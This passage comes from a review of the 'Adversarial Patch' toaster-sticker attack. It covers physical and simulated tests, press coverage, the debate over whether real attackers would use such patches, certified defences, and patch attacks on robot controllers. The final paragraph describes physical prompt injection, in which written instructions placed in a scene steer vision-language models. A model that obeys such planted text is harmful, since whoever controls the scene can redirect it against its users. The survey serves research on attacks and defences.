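Pintor and colleagues' printed test comes closer to this. They put each of their ten patches on a joystick, a sandal and a lemon, in three positions, and took 90 photographs. On the networks used for training, the patches succeeded roughly half as often as they had on stored images, or slightly less. They suggest that print quality or slight changes in the light may have altered the colours.

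On the unfamiliar standard networks, printed patches were not clearly less successful than pasted ones, and Inception v3 did worse against the printed ones. But with 90 photographs, 15.6% is 14 successes, and the margin of error is about 7 or 8 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is greater because the photographs show only three objects. Pintor and colleagues say that the printed results follow the same pattern as the stored ones, which is fair for the order of the groups but not for the individual figures.

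The printed patches again caused many errors without producing the chosen label. Inception v3 labelled 72% of the unpatched photographs correctly and only 13% of the patched ones. Part of that drop may come from the patch covering the object. At the other extreme, a network trained on far more pictures than the standard ImageNet set contains labelled all 90 patched photographs correctly.

Camera angle is another weak point in the claim that the patch works in the physical world. The advice to keep the sticker within 20 degrees of upright covers only turning it like a steering wheel. A camera viewing the sticker from the side sees it squeezed in one direction, and Brown and colleagues don't list this distortion among their training transformations.

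In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) studied how patch attacks depend on the patch's position and orientation in three dimensions. Training on a wider range of rotations improved success, but they also found a "fundamental cutoff limit" that depends on how far the patch turns away from the camera. Brown and colleagues stated that the attacker doesn't need to know the camera angle in advance. That can therefore be true only within limits, which they didn't measure.

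### Simulated patches and real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) objects to both of the usual ways of testing a patch, and cites "Adversarial Patch" as an example of each. It argues that tests with printed patches are realistic but too small to support statistical conclusions, while pasting patches into stored images gives plenty of data but leaves out the lighting and physical constraints of a real scene.

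Their alternative is a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs. For each sign, they estimated how a patch stuck on it would look, including the perspective and the light. To match the light, they replaced each pixel value v of the patch with αv + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. For example, if a sign in shade had the invented values α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, black would change from 0 to 0.1 and white from 1 to 0.5, so the patch would lose more than half of its contrast. To choose and check their method, they photographed 11 real signs with and without a patch in four scenes.

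They compared this with a simpler simulation, in which they pasted a drawn sign at a random place on a street photograph and tilted it by up to 15 degrees. An attack counted as successful if an object detector that had found the sign then missed or mislabelled it. With a patch 10 inches square, attacks on the detector Faster R-CNN succeeded 73.1% of the time in the simple simulation and 39.2% under realistic conditions. For another detector, YOLOF, the rates were 88.6% and 38.9%.

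The simple simulation didn't reliably show which types of sign were most vulnerable, so subtracting a fixed amount from its success rates wouldn't correct them. Larger patches narrowed the gap between simulated and realistic results. With two patches of 10 by 20 inches on each sign, success against Faster R-CNN was 99.6% in the simple simulation and 82.0% under realistic conditions. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' Demitasse test, which also needed a larger patch.

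REAP doesn't supply the missing success rate for the toaster sticker, because Hingun and colleagues attacked detectors, put the patch on the sign itself and counted any wrong label as a success. But Brown and colleagues' curves come from the same general kind of simulation, with patches pasted at random positions and no adjustment for light, so it would be unwise to assume that a 90% success rate on stored pictures means 90% in front of a camera.

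Lighting mattered more than perspective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. This casts doubt on the claim that an attacker needs no prior knowledge of the lighting. As a remedy, they added random colour changes while computing the patch, an approach similar to expectation over transformation, but the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed rose only from 15.4% to 16.1% at most.

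## How the paper was received and what became of its warning

The toaster sticker reached the general press within about a week of the preprint. At the start of January 2018, BBC News published *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech*. The researchers had computed the pattern from the classifiers' gradients over ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the BBC wrongly said they had made it "by sampling hundreds of photographs of the appliance". Otherwise the article kept close to the experiments. It reported that the pattern worked consistently once it filled at least 10% of the scene, and it did not mention cars.

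Gizmodo, which credited the BBC, left out the size and brought up cars. Its writer conceded that mistaking a banana for a toaster is hardly a menace to society, but warned of danger if "thousands of pounds of metal rolling down the highway can only see toasters". Brown and colleagues had not tested cars or object detectors. The same article quotes their prediction about detectors, which implies that a car using one would still detect the road.

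In Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, published the same month, Anish Athalye, who helped make the turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle, raised the worry about cars. He speculated that an attack could make a car ignore a stop sign, or hide a bomb from a baggage scanner. He was thinking of a road sign that looks normal to everyone except the car, which he called "a much scarier scenario", rather than the toaster patch, because he thought people would investigate a psychedelic sign. The article also claimed that the patch works in any lighting or orientation, although the patch's makers advised keeping the sticker close to upright.

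### Uptake among researchers

The code for the patch appeared as a notebook in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks and defences, so other researchers didn't have to reconstruct the method from a short paper. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a testing library that began at IBM, has its own version. Surveys treat the attack as a standard baseline, sometimes under the name "GoogleAp". Students also work with it in the Amsterdam course exercise.

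Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, reprint the 2017 paper's objective almost symbol for symbol. They also write that LaVAN's patches, unlike the original ones, need not overlap the main object, although the original toaster sticker lay beside the banana. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with fooling object detectors in the real world, which they never attempted, and journalists have also sometimes credited the paper with more than it tested.

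### The argument about realistic attackers

In July 2018, Justin Gilmer, who co-wrote "Adversarial Patch", and other colleagues returned to the question of who would use such attacks. They looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with a change nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. That supports the decision to use a conspicuous patch. But they also asked whether an attacker would bother to fool a classifier at all, which raises doubts about the patch as a practical threat.

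Their main example is the stop sign. Computing stickers that make a car misread a sign takes effort and expertise, and the stickers may not work on the car's actual software. Anyone can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down works every time, in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over. By the same reasoning, a person who can leave a sticker next to a banana can usually cover the banana with a cloth instead.

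The best reply is that some attackers need the object to stay visible. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Covering the boxers would defeat the purpose, but viewers watching for free will tolerate an odd border or a crude crop. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person also needs the victim to stay recognisable. A patch in the corner would suit both attackers, who would lose little if people noticed it.

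This reply works better for visible changes in general than for the toaster patch. The pirate only needs the software to miss the match, whatever it reports instead, so a universal patch with a chosen label does more than the pirate needs. Pirates already manage by cropping or by filming a television screen. The case for a patch is stronger when the attacker can't reach the object, or needs a specific wrong answer that covering the object wouldn't produce.

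Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, added a separate view that favours the patch somewhat more. He argued that, for security, it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. Anyone can print the patch from an image file, so its errors are certainly repeatable, though the weak transfer in the ImageNet-Patch tests suggests that they are not always widely shared. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender gains a large advantage when the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on examples of the attack. Posting a toaster patch online gives defenders such an example.

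### Defences against small changes, and defences against patches

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the warning that defences against small perturbations are not enough. They attacked the best defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time, which its makers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit. When Gilmer's group changed only background pixels, by any amount, the classifier withstood none of the attacks. Drawing randomly oriented lines across the digits also caused errors. This took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the network. People could still read the digits. The test used tiny greyscale images and no patch, but it supports the warning more directly than anything in "Adversarial Patch".

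Defences aimed at patches soon followed. In 2018 Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed Local Gradients Smoothing, which finds areas where pixel values change abruptly, as in a noisy patch, and smooths them before the picture reaches the classifier. In 2020 Chiang, Ni and colleagues broke this defence and another that also cleans the picture first, using patches computed to take the cleaning into account. The same year Rao, Stutz and Schiele tried adversarial patch training, in which classifiers are trained on pictures containing patches, each placed where it does the most harm. This made the classifiers considerably more resistant without reducing their accuracy on ordinary pictures, though a stronger attack than those they tested might still succeed.

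A certified defence can, within limits. For a given picture, it proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever the pattern and wherever the patch sits. One method, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020 and Khanal and colleagues build on, does this by voting. The classifier sees one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, and each strip votes for a label. In a picture w pixels wide, with a strip of width s starting at every column, a patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 strips. At worst, all of those votes move from the leading label to its nearest rival. The answer is therefore safe if the lead is larger than

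2(m + s − 1).

In a picture 224 pixels wide, with strips 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the picture. It can touch 50 of the 224 strips, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If "banana" has 170 votes and "toaster" 40, the worst patch leaves "banana" ahead by 120 to 90. But a toaster patch big enough to succeed reliably, about 71 pixels wide, can touch 89 strips, so the lead must exceed 178 votes. Few pictures are likely to have a lead that large.

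### Where patch defences stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates mostly cover patches much smaller than the toaster patch needs to be. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports results for patches covering 2% of each ImageNet picture. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, three earlier methods certified 64.9% of pictures and a new one certified 72.7%. These certificates guarantee that the system will raise a warning if a patch changes its answer, but they don't guarantee the right label.

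*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improves PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the classifier's output stays the same. Ordinary classifiers often fail this check because they misclassify partly covered signs. Against patches covering 2.4% of the picture, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test pictures on two networks. Training the same networks on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The defense requires 666 passes through the network for each picture.

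*Filtered-ViT* combines the voting method with a filter that suppresses suspicious areas. Khanal and colleagues pasted LaVAN-style patches into the corners of ImageNet pictures. They report 53.2% robust accuracy (their measure of correct answers that survive the attack) with one patch covering 1% of the picture, compared with 43.8% for the best earlier method they tested. Robust accuracy was 46.3% with four such patches and 36.7% with a single patch covering 4%.

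These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The researchers report no attack designed to get around their filter, and that kind of attack defeated Local Gradients Smoothing. The filter also runs before the voting and can use an attention map of the whole picture, so a patch might affect strips it doesn't touch. In that case, the proof would no longer apply as it stands. Oddly, accuracy on unattacked pictures varies with the size and number of patches, from 85.1% down to 67.5%, and the researchers don't explain why.

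Attacks designed around a particular defence remain a serious problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) concludes that they can substantially bypass existing defences. One defence was easy to bypass, but another was largely unaffected.

Many defences look for the conspicuousness that the original patch relied on. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested a "Google Patch" aimed at "toaster" against six patch defences, and it succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time, depending on the defence. Their own patches, which blend into the picture, got past all six. They computed each of these patches for a single picture, with full knowledge of the network. Brown and colleagues had thought attackers could do without such camouflage, and to achieve it Dutta and Zhang had to give up the universal, printable patch.

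### Patches against robots

Much of the current work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. An attack succeeds if the robot fails its task, so a patch needs no target label. Most measurements come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed a patch on one robot controller and tried it unchanged on four others. They placed the patch, which was 25 centimetres square, under an object the robot had to handle. The table gives the share of 400 simulated attempts in which the robot completed its task. The last column gives the range of that share when the patch was placed at three other spots on the tabletop.

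| Controller | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch under the object | Same patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 80.25–91.25% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 41.25% | 76.75–88.00% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% | 75.25–86.25% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 50.00–77.00% |

This is much stronger transfer than image classifiers showed in the ImageNet-Patch tests, though the two experiments count success differently. The patch's effect also depends heavily on its position. Away from the object, it usually did far less damage, roughly as much as a random pattern placed under the object. When Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second of two objects, the robot nearly always failed the task, but usually after handling the first object correctly. They also printed the patch and report that it disrupted a real robot, but the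 main text gives no success rate.

The objection about realistic attackers applies here too, since someone who can slide a patch under a bowl could also take the bowl away. A patch has a clearer advantage if it can make the robot do something specific. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using patches that resemble ordinary pictures. In simulation, their patches made the controller OpenVLA fail 86.0% of its tasks and π0-FAST fail all of them. The two controllers already failed 39.5% and 20.8% of tasks with a harmless patch in view, so the adversarial patches account for only part of the failures.

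Han and colleagues call this a black-box attack, although it does not rely on transfer. They had no access to the controller's internals, but could query it up to 204,800 times for each patch. They also tested a printed patch on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back. This demonstration is more striking than the banana photographs, but both lack a count of trials.

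Patches transferred to a controller without querying it have produced very uneven results. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, computed a universal patch on OpenVLA and cut the success rate of a controller derived from OpenVLA from 98.25% to 5.75%. The success rate was 40.25% in a condition they call "physical", in which they computed the patch on a model trained with real recordings but still ran the tasks in the simulator. When Han and colleagues tried the same method against π0-FAST, the controller failed 26.0% of its tasks, barely more than with a harmless patch. Han's team may not have tuned the method as well as its inventors did, but part of the difference is probably because the two controllers in the original test were closely related.

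### Patches against models that describe pictures

It is less clear how well universal patches work against vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports effective attacks on models including BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, mainly on stored images. It still describes making universal patches that are reliable and hard to notice across varied pictures as "a challenging task".

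Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, made one shared patch for models that interpret infrared images and tested it digitally and in recorded infrared video. It worsened the models' labels, captions and answers to questions. The attacker in their study can't see the network's weights but can read its internal description of each picture, which a commercial service would not normally reveal.

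Attackers have a simpler option against models that can read. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that places written instructions in the scene for the model to follow. It reports digital and physical trials on ten models. This attack may need only a legible sign, whereas making the toaster patch required five networks and an optimization.
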